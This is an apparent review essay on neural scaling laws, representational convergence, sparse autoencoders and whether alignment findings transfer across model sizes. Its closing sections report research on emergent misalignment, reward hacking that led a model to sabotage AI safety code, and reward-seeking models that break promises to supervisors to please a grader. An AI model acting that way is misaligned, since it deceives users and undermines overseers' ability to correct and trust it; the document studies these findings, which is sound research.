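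With strong weight decay, superposition is weak. The network represents roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it ignores. If the feature frequencies pᵢ fall as i^(−1.2), the loss falls only as m^(−0.2). The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

When Liu and colleagues instead pushed the rows towards length 1, the network represented every feature, and the loss came mainly from overlaps. For directions spread evenly through m dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. In a layer of 1,000 units, two directions typically overlap by about 0.03. The loss was close to a power law with an exponent near 1 whether the feature frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly. The exponent changed only when a few features were much more common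 than the rest. For frequencies proportional to i^(−a), it was approximately the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1), so it starts to rise when a exceeds 1.5.

Within the toy model, this result is closer to universality than the regression result. The exponent is the same across a range of feature frequencies, and the geometry explains why.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions, as W. The average squared overlap between W's rows fell roughly as 1/m. Excluding the irreducible part, the loss fell in inverse proportion to width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. For Hoffmann's models, they inferred a power of 0.88 ± 0.06 by multiplying 0.35, the exponent relating loss to the number of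 parameters, by 2.52, the exponent relating the number of parameters to width.

Both values are near 1, but about two error bars below it. The match also does not establish the mechanism. Completely random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m too, so finding that average in a language model is little evidence of how the model arranged its directions. Liu and colleagues cite a different toy model in which the loss is also proportional to 1/m, because many units perform the same task and their errors average out. They also acknowledge that real models lose accuracy in the layers that process the text, which their toy model omits. Developers usually add layers as they widen a network, so width alone may not be responsible for the measured exponent.

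### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

In both regression and weak superposition, the power law in the loss comes from a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data do not. They built a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links and generated sequences by moving from each node to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the node frequencies nor the step frequencies follow a power law. Yet when two-layer transformers learned to predict the next node, their loss fell as a power law in both model size and the amount of data.

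They also simplified natural language in stages. In the simplest version, each token depends only on the one before it. For more realistic versions, they trained transformers with one or two layers on educational web text and used the text these models generated as new training data. The table gives the average exponents for two-layer transformers trained on each kind of data with μP.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
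|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the 8,000-node graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Language, each token chosen from the previous one | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural language | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The exponent for model size falls as the text becomes more complex, while the exponent for data changes much less across the four kinds of language. Even for the random graphs, the exponents depend on the size of the graph. They were 0.67 and 0.68 on a graph with 1,000 nodes built by the same rule. An Ising model's critical exponents, by contrast, do not depend on how many spins it has.

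The training method may also matter. With the standard parameterization, the exponent for model size on natural language was about 0.35 instead of 0.5. But Barkeshli and colleagues also used longer contexts and larger batches in those runs, so μP may not explain the difference. They call the evidence preliminary.

### Exponents predicted from language

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, February 2026) uses two statistics of the text to predict how loss falls as the amount of training data grows. The first is how the correlation between two tokens weakens with the number of tokens n between them, approximately as n^(−β). The second is how the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next token that remains given n tokens of context, falls toward its limit as n^(−γ).

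The argument compares a signal with its noise. In a sample of P tokens, random fluctuations in a measured correlation are about 1/√P. A network can therefore use correlations only up to the distance where n^(−β) equals 1/√P, which gives a horizon of

n\* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If the network quickly learns to use everything within this horizon, its reducible loss is set by the conditional entropy at n\*. It therefore falls as P to the power −α_D, where

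α_D = γ/(2β)

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on both, starting at about 98 million parameters, and also trained LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. For each amount of data, they checked that a larger network would not do better.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
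|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted α_D, first five points of the loss curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted α_D, longest range reported | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

With the predicted exponents, doubling the data reduces the loss by about 12 per cent on TinyStories and 9 per cent on WikiText. The theory also predicts a data collapse. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the loss for predictions based on n previous tokens, for different values of n. When they multiplied this loss by n^γ and plotted it against P/n^(2β), the curves nearly coincided.

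The result is impressive because neither exponent in the formula was adjusted to fit the loss curves. But measuring γ still relied partly on neural networks. Nobody can count every possible context of a dozen tokens, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the conditional entropy from the predictions of trained models. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. For WikiText, however, the central value comes from only three points.

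The fitted exponent on TinyStories also drifts downward as the fit includes more data. The theory predicts a deviation once the horizon approaches the longest context the network can read, so the drift does not refute it, but the theory can be tested only over a short range. In these experiments the horizon reached a few tens of tokens, while current language models can read contexts of more than 100,000. In one anomaly, the LLaMA-style curves collapsed best with β near 0.65, which would imply an α_D of 0.25, although the measured loss was still compatible with 0.185.

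The exponents in this table are much smaller than the data exponents of about 0.5 that Barkeshli and colleagues found. The datasets and networks differ, and so do the fits. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes to the total loss and entropy, without subtracting an irreducible part. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that omitting this subtraction can more than halve the fitted exponent. The agreement between prediction and measurement may therefore hold only for effective exponents over a limited range, and not for the exponents that would be measured with very large amounts of data.

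### Comparison with critical exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures may form a universality class, whose members would share an exponent on any given dataset, though the exponent would vary between datasets. Shallow networks and kernel methods would probably be outside the class, because they learn too slowly within the horizon. The experiments support a small part of this proposal, since GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers have compatible exponents on TinyStories.

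Such a class would be useful, but it would not determine the exponent. The Ising model is so powerful because a physicist can predict a fluid's β from its class alone. To predict α_D, a researcher has to measure two properties of the particular text, and α_D can take any value in a continuous range. Baxter's eight-vertex model also has continuously varying exponents, but physicists can trace the variation to a marginal coupling. For neural networks, no one has shown which properties of a dataset are irrelevant in the renormalization sense, so researchers can't use the exponent for children's stories to predict the exponent for computer code.

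A matching power law is limited evidence for any particular mechanism, because several mechanisms can produce one. Missed modes in a regression, overlapping features and a growing horizon all do, as does a toy model by Eric Michaud and colleagues in which a network learns separate skills whose frequencies follow a power law. These explanations could each be right in different circumstances. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something that should affect the exponent differently under different explanations, such as the frequencies of the features or the correlations between distant tokens, and see whether the exponent changes as predicted.

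Finally, all these laws describe average loss. Magnetization is also an average, but it is the quantity physicists wanted to predict. Average loss can hide rare behaviour almost completely. Suppose a network behaves badly on one token in a million, and training changes its loss on those tokens by 10. The average changes by only 0.00001, far too little to notice on a loss curve near 2. Similarly, Liu and colleagues say that two language models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition might differ in how well they reason or respond to further training.

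## Controlled comparison: whether separately trained networks learn the same things

Two networks with the same average loss can work differently inside. To test whether they do, researchers train several networks that differ in one respect, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, and compare what the networks learn. Machine-learning papers often use "universality" to mean that separately trained networks learn similar internal features. A less ambiguous name for this is "representational convergence".

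Universality in physics includes an explanation of which details do not matter and why, whereas representational convergence is only an observed similarity between networks. Simon and colleagues suggest comparing it to convergent evolution, in which species that solve similar problems arrive at similar solutions. Knowing that sharks and dolphins both have fins does not tell a biologist which features of another sea animal will match theirs.

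### Group operations

The cleanest comparisons use tasks small enough for researchers to work out the whole algorithm a network has learned. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, such as the rotations of a polygon or the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two operations, a and b, and has to output their composition ab.

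Representation theory, a branch of mathematics, assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g) so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use these matrices in three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is largest when c = ab.

For addition modulo n, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, ρ(a) is a rotation by 2πka/n and the score is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n). Each whole number k, called a frequency, gives a different representation. Most groups have several representations, and a network can use one of them or a combination.

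Chughtai and colleagues trained fully connected networks and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and found signs of this algorithm in all of them. In one network trained to reorder five objects, two representations accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the output scores. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that encoded ρ(ab) for the larger of the two, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 that random guessing would give.

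The choice of representations was much less regular. Across 50 seeds, with the group, data and architecture fixed, networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Most learned two, but some learned more. Transformers learned fewer than fully connected networks, although they had more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues call a shared family of solutions "weak universality" and identical features and circuits "strong universality". They found evidence only for the weak form.

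*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) soon challenged even the weak form. It used an identical set-up, found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, and concluded that they use cosets, which are sets of elements that share some property. For instance, all the reorderings that move the first object to fourth place form a coset. If b moves the first object to fourth place, and a moves whatever is in fourth place to second, then ab moves the first object to second place. Enough facts of this kind determine ab.

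Functions built on cosets also concentrate on a few representations, so the 85 per cent figure fits both accounts. The removal experiment shows that the network needs certain directions in its hidden layer, but not how it computes them. The networks in both studies were alike, but the researchers disagreed about what the networks had in common.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with different architectures on the same task, addition modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer, whose attention mechanism adjusts how strongly each input contributes, and the other kept those strengths constant. Both networks placed the numbers around circles but used the circles differently.

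The ordinary transformer added angles, much as a clock hand at 10 moves on three hours to 1. Adding angles this way requires multiplying the inputs, which attention makes possible. The network with constant attention instead averaged the two points and worked out which "pizza slice" the midpoint was in, which requires only an absolute value. With w = 2πk/59, the scores for an answer c are

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
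- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and it makes the two algorithms easy to tell apart. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The pizza algorithm therefore cannot distinguish the pairs, although their sums differ.

When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75 per cent. The network's accuracy rose from 33 per cent with one circle to 91 per cent with three, because each frequency puts different pairs opposite each other. The ordinary transformer got every answer right with three circles. The absolute-value step was at first observed only as a relationship between inputs and outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes*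 (2024) later explained how the layer carries it out, as a form of numerical integration.

Zhong and colleagues also varied attention strength and network width, and found sharp transitions between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. A modest change in architecture changed the algorithm itself, whereas changing the seed in the group experiments changed only which representations the networks used.

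### One algorithm at a coarser level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They trained fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers, using many seeds and moduli. In nearly all cases, a neuron's response varied with the input number as a cosine wave of a single frequency. If we list the numbers in steps suited to that frequency, the waves from clocks, pizzas and fully connected networks look the same. Each neuron is active on a run of neighbouring numbers in that list, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset.

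The network then combines these sets in a way that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Dividing a number from 0 to 90 by 7 and by 13 leaves two remainders that together identify the number. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. The network's sets have blurred edges, but adding up the scores from several frequencies still singles out one answer.

Unlike the earlier accounts, this one predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only as the logarithm of the modulus n. By the account's theorem, six random frequencies are enough for n = 59, and nine for n = 5,900, to give a 95 per cent probability that every wrong answer scores below the right one by at least a tenth of the top score. The number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and fully connected networks did grow logarithmically. The exception was networks with one hidden layer and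 no trainable embedding, which learn every available frequency (29 for n = 59).

The result brings work on modular addition into line with Stander's cosets, and it holds across moduli, so it is more than a relabelling. But clocks and pizzas still differ in a way that might matter, because only pizzas have trouble with opposite pairs. Whether the two networks "learn the same thing" therefore depends on the behaviour in question. Physicists can calculate which differences disappear at large scales, whereas McCracken and colleagues chose the level of description at which the networks agree after studying what they had learned.

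### Neurons and generated images

Nobody can write out the full algorithm of a large model, so researchers compare such models statistically. One method is to run the same text through two networks and look for pairs of neurons that are active on the same words. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues did this for five GPT-2 language models that differed only in their random seeds. Only 1 to 5 per cent of the neurons had close counterparts in the other models, though this is far more than chance would produce.

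Separately trained networks can agree much more closely in their outputs than in their neurons. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which diffusion models with different architectures, some convolutional and one a transformer, produced nearly identical images from the same noise.

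Some of this agreement is expected, because the best possible way to remove noise depends only on the data and the noise, not on the network. But a model that did this perfectly for its training set would only reproduce the training images. So architectures that generate the same new image must also depart from perfect memorization in the same way. Simon and colleagues cite work that predicts this behaviour fairly accurately by assuming that networks favour local patterns and adapt to geometric structure. The experiment compares only inputs and outputs, so the models may compute the same function in different ways.

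### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They named the idea after Plato's theory of ideal forms. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly to it, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to its caption. They then scored each pair of models by the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists shared, counting an image and its own caption as a match. Stronger language models had higher scores.

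The scores are low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and got 0.135, which means the two lists shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

#### Corrections for width and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on similarity measures even when they have nothing in common. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of samples at once. Its value for two unrelated representations grows with the ratio of dimensions to samples, so wider models can score higher on the same samples. Deeper models can also score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every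 layer of the other and report the best match. With more layers, a high score by chance is more likely.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, so that they no longer belonged to their images, and recomputed the best match each time. They took as a threshold τ the value that only 5 per cent of these scores exceed, and rescaled the real score s to

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

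or to zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

When they applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which samples are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

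#### What exactly converges

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that shared neighbours and CKA differ in two ways, since the first is local and ignores distances while the second is global and uses them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the samples in a minimum spanning tree, the network with the shortest total length of links, and counts the links that two models share. This measure also kept rising with capability after Gröger's correction. When the lengths of shared links had to agree closely as well, the scores at one of the stricter settings fell to about 6 per cent of their original values, both locally and globally.

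Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) weakened both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always links each sample to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the models shared, so the "global" measure mostly repeats the local one. They also showed that Gröger's correction can remove a trend, because the best match among shuffled layers depends on the models' effective dimension. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA still rose with the size of the language model. Whether the overall geometry converges is therefore an open question.

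The score also depends on the number of samples. Koepke and colleagues found that the score for ten neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008 when they used 15 million images instead of 1,024. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on their large collections. Among millions of pictures, a vision model may match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with others about the same make. Shi and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of millions is a much finer test than ten out of a thousand, which explains at least part of the drop. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of samples instead, the score stayed stable.

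"Coarse" here refers to larger groups of similar pictures within one dataset, not to a coarse-grained description of either network. Agreement at coarse scales and disagreement at fine ones therefore doesn't by itself show that the networks belong to the same universality class.

#### Newer models and other data

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that the newest no longer followed the original trend on reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced much of the problem to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between similarity to a vision model and performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with Wikipedia's noisy captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. The correlation was still 0.59 when those descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length,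 so the quality of the captions was mainly what mattered. Similarity to a vision model did not correlate significantly with performance on school mathematics problems.

Even with better descriptions, a gap remains between vision and language models. In Herbst's experiments, the best scores between separately trained vision and language models were a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues separately tested detailed captions and found that agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which vision and language models agree on roughly which everyday scenes belong together, but it does not show that they are approaching a single representation.

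### Sloppy models

Networks may also behave alike because most of their differences hardly affect their predictions. A model is sloppy if this is true of most combinations of its parameters. The Fisher information matrix makes the idea precise. If a model with parameters θ gives outcome y the probability p(y|θ), the entries of the matrix are

gᵢⱼ = average of (∂ log p/∂θᵢ)(∂ log p/∂θⱼ)

where the average is over the outcomes the model predicts. Changing the parameters by small amounts δθᵢ then changes the predictions by

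D ≈ ½ Σ gᵢⱼ δθᵢ δθⱼ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters, and a step of length ε along it gives D ≈ ½λε², where λ is its eigenvalue. In a sloppy model the eigenvalues span many powers of ten. A few "stiff" combinations with large eigenvalues determine the predictions, and the many sloppy ones barely affect them.

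Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of two radioactive substances with decay rates of 1 and 1.2, and we measure only the total amount left, at evenly spaced times. Raising both rates changes the total noticeably, but raising one and lowering the other changes it very little because the effects nearly cancel. The eigenvalues for these two changes differ by a factor of about 170. Neural networks even have eigenvalues of exactly zero. For example, if we double the weights and the constant that feed into a ReLU unit and halve the weights leading out of it, the output stays the same.

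A model can be sloppy without a notion of distance, local interactions or a fixed point. The irrelevant couplings of a magnet are also sloppy when measured at large scales. But the two decay rates are sloppy without coarse-graining, so finding sloppiness in a network is not evidence of a renormalization flow.

Mao and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, looked for this kind of simplicity in training. Networks with different architectures have no parameters in common, so the researchers compared their predictions. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and a network's predictions for all of them amount to 450,000 independent numbers. During training, these numbers trace a path through a 450,000-dimensional space. They varied the architecture, size, optimizer, regularization, data augmentation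 and initial weights, but all the paths lay close to the same surface, which had only a few effective dimensions.

Some of this agreement is automatic. Untrained networks are all close to guessing, and fully trained ones all label the training images correctly, so the paths start and end in similar places. The route between is more informative. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the networks share this route for some reason other than a lack of flexibility, because they can all fit the training data perfectly. It analyses linear networks, which follow similar paths and are simple enough to solve, and concludes that the low dimension comes from the task. If so, another task could produce a different surface.

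Sloppiness also depends on the quantity measured. An instrument that detected only the first radioactive substance would be very sensitive to the combination of rates that is hard to determine from the total. Similarly, two networks can differ in ways that barely affect their predictions on one set of images but greatly affect them on another.

### What likeness supports

When networks differ only in their random seed, we can generalize from the features they share by ordinary statistical inference. If all 50 networks in a sample have some feature, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 94 per cent of networks trained in the same way have it. A researcher who studies one such network can then expect the others to share that feature, but not the features that varied between seeds, such as the representations in the group experiments.

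For some training objectives, theorems can replace comparisons between sampled networks. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training gives nearly the same representation each time, up to a simple transformation such as a linear map. These results are closer to a derivation than the comparisons are, but they concern repeated training of one model on the same data distribution, while a toy model usually differs from its target in both architecture and data.

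Networks that are similar in one part can differ in another. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.875 between language models' representations before they reach a decision, and 0.274 afterwards. The models encoded their inputs similarly but then used them differently. Predicting a model's decisions therefore requires evidence about the later stage.

The similarity between separately trained models can also disappear on new data. In *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match such models without paired examples. This worked on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, but failed on four other datasets, which included environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans. Medical images were the hardest because little of their variation was related to the text. The researchers also used random-matrix theory to predict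 how many paired examples such data require. Like the Harris criterion for impurities, this calculation identifies a measurable property that determines when a simple approach stops working.

No comparable calculation exists for changes in a network's size or architecture. The transitions between the clock and pizza algorithms were sharp, so a researcher who trained networks on only one side of a transition could find the same algorithm with every seed and see no sign of the other.

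## Transfer experiments: alignment findings tested on small and large models

Alignment researchers lack a theory of which differences between networks matter, but they can repeat an experiment on models of different sizes. Finding an effect in every model is the weakest kind of agreement. Agreement is stronger if the effect also changes in the same direction in every model, and stronger still if it has the same magnitude. Research on superposition, emergent misalignment and reward-seeking contains many examples of the weakest kind and very few of the strongest.

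### From a toy model to sparse autoencoders

Anthropic's 2022 toy model of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, suggested a tool for studying real models. If a network stores features as overlapping directions and uses only a few at a time, an algorithm might be able to recover them from the network's activity. A sparse autoencoder attempts this. It takes the activity x of one layer, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, turns it into a much longer list f, and tries to rebuild x from f:

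f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in f, so most entries of f are zero for any given text. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry and try to work out what that entry represents.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) presents this path from a hypothesis to a toy experiment to a practical tool as a model for other research. Anthropic researchers trained autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, in 2024. The autoencoders for Claude had up to 34 million features. One feature was active on pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and on mentions of it in several languages. When the researchers held that feature at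 ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Other features responded to deception, flattery and security flaws in code.

The autoencoders in the same work did not capture all of the model's concepts. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. At OpenAI, Leo Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, its loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

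Researchers later tested whether the features are useful for anything simpler methods can't do. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 datasets, using either autoencoder features or the network's raw activity. The features gave no consistent advantage, even when data were scarce or mislabelled. A Google DeepMind team found that a simple linear classifier on raw activity detected harmful requests better than one using autoencoder features, and gave autoencoder research a lower priority. Common summary scores for autoencoders are also weak evidence, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can score about as well as those trained on networks that have learned.

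There is also no fixed number of features to find. Greenspan and colleagues describe how a single "scientist" feature splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the list f gets longer. They compare this to looking at a physical system at finer resolution. Researchers currently choose the length of the list themselves. Ideally it would match the finest structure the network has learned, and Greenspan and colleagues hope that methods based on renormalization will eventually supply that length.

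#### Whether this vindicates the toy model

In the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, a critical review of the survey by Simon and colleagues, the reviewer says that toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory. The reviewer's reason is that at least one leading AI company uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production.

That is good evidence for the tool, but it doesn't show that large networks are like the toy model. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) roughly summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped develop the idea of superposition and now argues that networks mostly don't use it. In Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, about 90 per cent of neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2 to 4 per cent looked like arbitrary mixtures. Sparse autoencoders mostly found copies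 of existing neurons. When Cammarata restricted layers to very few neurons, the neurons seemed to stay interpretable, whereas one would expect more mixing based on the toy model.

This is one audit of one model, and it depends on a judgement about what counts as a single job. The overlaps that Liu and colleagues measured in language models are also inconclusive, since random directions would overlap about as much. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises the possibility that networks do use superposition but many of the features mean nothing to a human reader. An autoencoder could then work perfectly and still leave much of the network unexplained.

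Large models, like the toy model, have many directions with a recognizable meaning, and researchers can use these directions to change a model's behaviour. The toy model did not provide a reliable estimate of how many features a large model has or how much of the model's computation those features explain. It was a very good source of ideas, but nobody has shown that it is a minimal model of Claude or Qwen.

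### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, which is broadly bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including praise for the enslavement of humans by AI, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

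The controls make the experiment convincing. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed aligned, and so did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in the examples asked for it for a security class. The effect therefore depends on the apparent intention behind the code, not just on the code being insecure.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then looked for the effect in much smaller models. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports instead of the code.

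| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | about 50% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | about 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | Insecure code | about 6% |
| Larger Qwen2.5 models | Harmful advice | up to 40% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Harmful advice | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Harmful advice | 8% |

The table does not support a single conclusion about the effect of size. Among the models trained on insecure code, the newest and most capable has the highest misalignment rate, but GPT-4o mini showed almost no misalignment. The half-billion-parameter Qwen, which is far less capable than GPT-4o mini, has a higher rate after training on harmful advice than a model 64 times its size trained on insecure code. Model family matters too, since the Gemma models were harder to misalign than the others. Small models also often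 fail to give a usable answer. Nearly a third of the smallest Qwen's answers were incoherent, so its 8 per cent rate is not quite comparable to 8 per cent in a larger model.

A negative result in a small model can reflect how the model was trained as much as its size. Someone who had tested only insecure code on small models might well have concluded that emergent misalignment requires a large model, but better datasets produced it in small ones too.

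#### Results on frontier models

In all the small-model experiments, researchers plant the bad data deliberately. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether the effect could also arise from something closer to ordinary training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They chose tasks from Anthropic's real coding environments that a model could pass by cheating, and used documents or prompts to give the model information about how to cheat.

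When the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in other ways. When asked to work on a codebase for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but left it misaligned on some agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other misalignment, which fits Betley's finding that the apparent intention matters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which this remedy could still produce undesirable behaviour.

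*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* closely follows the Anthropic procedure in public programming environments and reports some of the same misalignment. The experiment had to leave out problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, partly to make training more efficient. A task's difficulty depends on the model, so repeating an experiment on a stronger or weaker model usually requires changing the experiment.

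One of the better results from sparse autoencoders also came from studying emergent misalignment. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's features before and after harmful fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly predicted the misalignment. The model became more misaligned when they raised the feature's activity and less misaligned when they lowered it. Training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored good behaviour.

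Emergent misalignment has carried over from models with half a billion parameters to production models, which also behave worse outside the narrow task after fine-tuning. Its rate has not carried over, and nobody could have calculated the 50 per cent rate for GPT-4.1 from the results on small models.

### Reward-seeking

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever it thinks the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and measuring the effect on its behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

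To do this they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. Their first attempts described the preference of only one party, and failed. For example, a model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree with EU law, and adopted the style. They therefore set two parties against each other. In one version the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops, and in the other version the preferences are swapped. If R is the fraction of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

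R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers first converted each rate R to log-odds, ln[R/(1 − R)], because a rate that is already close to 0 or 1 can't move much further.

Researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, each trained to please a different party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. In contests between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the results changed little.

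In the honesty experiment, the model promises a supervisor something and can then complete the task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% broke the promise | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the difference grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. But the documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both versions lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting value at the earlier checkpoint. The difference between the two columns is therefore more reliable than either column alone.

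Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. Reward-seeking thus appeared in two quite different models, and it increased with more reinforcement learning in o3 and with training to cheat in gpt-oss. However, these comparisons are between stages or kinds of training, not model sizes.

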